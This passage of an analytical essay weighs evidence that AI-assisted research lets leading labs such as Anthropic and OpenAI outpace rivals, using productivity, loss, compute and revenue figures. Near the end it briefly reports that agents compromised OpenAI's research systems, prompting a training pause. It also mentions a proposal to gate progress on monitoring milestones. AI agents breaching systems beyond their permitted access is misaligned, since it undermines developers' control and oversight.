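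Code output gives another estimate of individual productivity gains. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculates that this implies a researcher's total output has more than doubled, if a line of code is worth as much as before, though some of his colleagues disagree.

Readers cannot properly check the Anthropic estimate, because the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said the removed details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. The acceleration also shows up mainly in models that outsiders have never used. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,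 the newsletter writer thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump.

OpenAI's pretraining loss shows a sharper break. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. METR calculated in November 2026 that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025.

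OpenAI credits most of this drop to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. The loss also does not measure anything that happens after pretraining. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on it, despite nearly three years of progress between them. Because the loss improved slowly at first, the later acceleration looks larger than it would on a broader measure.

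AI agents are still weak at choosing what to investigate. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents the questions behind two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The people who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. These reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and there were only two cases, but OpenAI's staff describe a similar division of labour. They credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's own agent, Codex.

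### What would show that the leader gains more

Evidence that AI speeds up a developer does not yet show that it speeds up the leader more than everyone else. A steady lag of three or four months does not settle the question either. If each developer's pace depends only on how good its own current model is, the follower goes through the same stages as the leader at the same speed, only later, and the lag in months stays constant whatever the returns exponent. If growth accelerates, the ratio of the leader's size to the follower's still increases.

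A shrinking lag would suggest that followers copy, or are better at research for their level. A lengthening lag would mean that the leader has some further advantage, such as more computing power or exclusive use of a model that its rivals cannot match. Isolating returns to size would require comparing several developers over the same months on the same tests, including their unreleased models, and allowing for the computing power each one used. The published figures do not permit this, because Anthropic's 1.9 is relative to the company's own past, while OpenAI's 16.4 points are set against an estimate for the whole frontier over a different period.

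Rivals can also use one another's released models, so the leader's exclusive advantage is only the difference between its best internal model and the best one that others can buy. A developer could measure that difference by giving randomly chosen research teams either the newest internal model or the best public one for a few months. OpenAI's surveys measured something similar, the value of having frontier agents rather than none. The median answer was that a team would give up 30 percent of its computing power to keep its agents for three months.

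Such a test may need to detect small differences. If the leader's AI let it move at 2 times the old pace and a rival's at 1.7 times, the leader would gain on the rival each year by an amount that took 3.6 months at the old pace. The leader could do that work in less than two months at its new pace. METR's interval for Anthropic alone runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which is far too wide to detect a gap of this size.

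### Computing power and revenue

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending grows about threefold a year. World computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. If the price of computing power stayed constant, Anthropic's share of the world total would therefore rise by about a fifth each year and OpenAI's would fall by about a tenth.

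Both companies are small compared with the firms that build most of the data centres. The Insider's *Google, Amazon, Microsoft и Meta с 2023 года вложили в ИИ-инфраструктуру* (2026) reports that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta invested more than $1.1 trillion in AI infrastructure between 2023 and June 2026 and plan to spend $745 billion in 2026. Anthropic is spending at an annual rate of almost $40 billion, about 5 percent of the four companies' planned total for 2026, and some of that money pays for the same data centres. The four are also running short of cash to expand. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell to $7 billion in a recent quarter, the lowest in a decade.

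Revenue offers a rough test of whether the larger developer grows faster. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, although OpenAI started out larger. With equal products and a returns exponent above 1, OpenAI would have grown faster. Anthropic may have had the better product for high-paying customers, so this does not rule out increasing returns, but any such returns were too weak to keep the smaller firm from growing faster.

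Anthropic's growth has since slowed. Its stock-market filing of November 2026 reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but quarterly growth fell from about 144 percent to 47 percent. The lower rate would still multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year, and a single quarter is weak evidence about the long run.

### The case for concentration

Korinek and Vipra (2025) argue that economies of scale and scope in computing, data and talent push the market for large AI models towards concentration. Economies of scale arise because a developer pays for training once, however many people use the model. If training costs $10 billion, a company with a billion users has to recover $10 from each, while one with 100 million users has to recover $100. Economies of scope arise because the same model can write programs, answer legal questions and run a customer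 service desk, so a developer can enter another market without building a new model.

Neither effect alone makes the leader's technology improve faster, but data from users might. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects that closed developers could pull ahead by continuously training their models on user feedback, which developers that only publish weights do not receive. More users would then lead to a better model, which would attract more users. This is a forecast, and the effect of the method is not yet known. The essay adds that only real revenue attracts further investment, and that closed developers have by far the larger share of that revenue.

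The industry could also become more concentrated if some developers fail. Tom Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those in railroad history could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. That would resemble the conquest game, since the survivor would take over the loser's staff, data centres and customers. Because free cash flow is already so low, developers without another profitable business would suffer most if investors lost confidence.

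Spillovers may also be weakening. Meta released its Llama models openly but kept its later Muse Spark closed. According to @IT, Moonshot AI tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8 model. Uncertain income from open models may be one reason. If spillovers are weakening, rivals will have less to build on just as the cost of staying at the frontier rises.

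### The case for contestability

The price of any given level of performance falls quickly. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* cites Mozilla's estimate that GPT-4-quality output cost about $20 per million tokens three years ago and costs about $0.40 now, a 50-fold fall, or about 3.7-fold a year. This makes older frontier performance cheap to offer and limits what a leader can charge for it. It helps less with reaching the next frontier, where spending has been rising about as fast as these prices have fallen.

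Followers can also learn directly from the leader's product through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Less than a week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were doing this illicitly and hinted at bans and sanctions. The accusations do not show how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3. Within days, 235 companies had responded by signing a letter against restrictions on open models, among them Nvidia, Microsoft and eventually Google and OpenAI. Many of the leader's suppliers and customers evidently want it to have competitors.

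Researchers who change employers take methods with them, and Epoch AI names talent alongside distillation as a possible way for Chinese and open-model companies to keep up. Ideas that spread this way are harder to count than downloads or prices, so the evidence is thinner. Publication is easier to observe, and developers differ in what they disclose. OpenAI released its loss figures, although they show competitors more clearly where it stands, while Anthropic withheld the explanation for its acceleration. The leading developers now share more scores than methods, although rivals would learn more from the methods.

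The strongest evidence that rivals can still contest the lead is how many of them can afford to continue. Google and Meta can pay for AI development out of advertising, and @IT reports that China supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai through a state fund of about $8 billion, among other means. That sum is about 1 percent of what the four American companies plan to spend in 2026, yet Moonshot AI was within three points of the leader in July. For one company to dominate, most of the others would have to stay behind for longer than their backers are willing to pay, but at present a lead usually lasts weeks.

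Leaders may also slow down by choice. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, after agents compromised its research systems. That pause lasted more than a quarter of the median time at the top. OpenAI has since proposed that developers agree on limits to pretraining loss and cross each one only after reaching a set milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. The most advanced developer would reach each limit first, and its rivals could gain on it until they reached the limit too.
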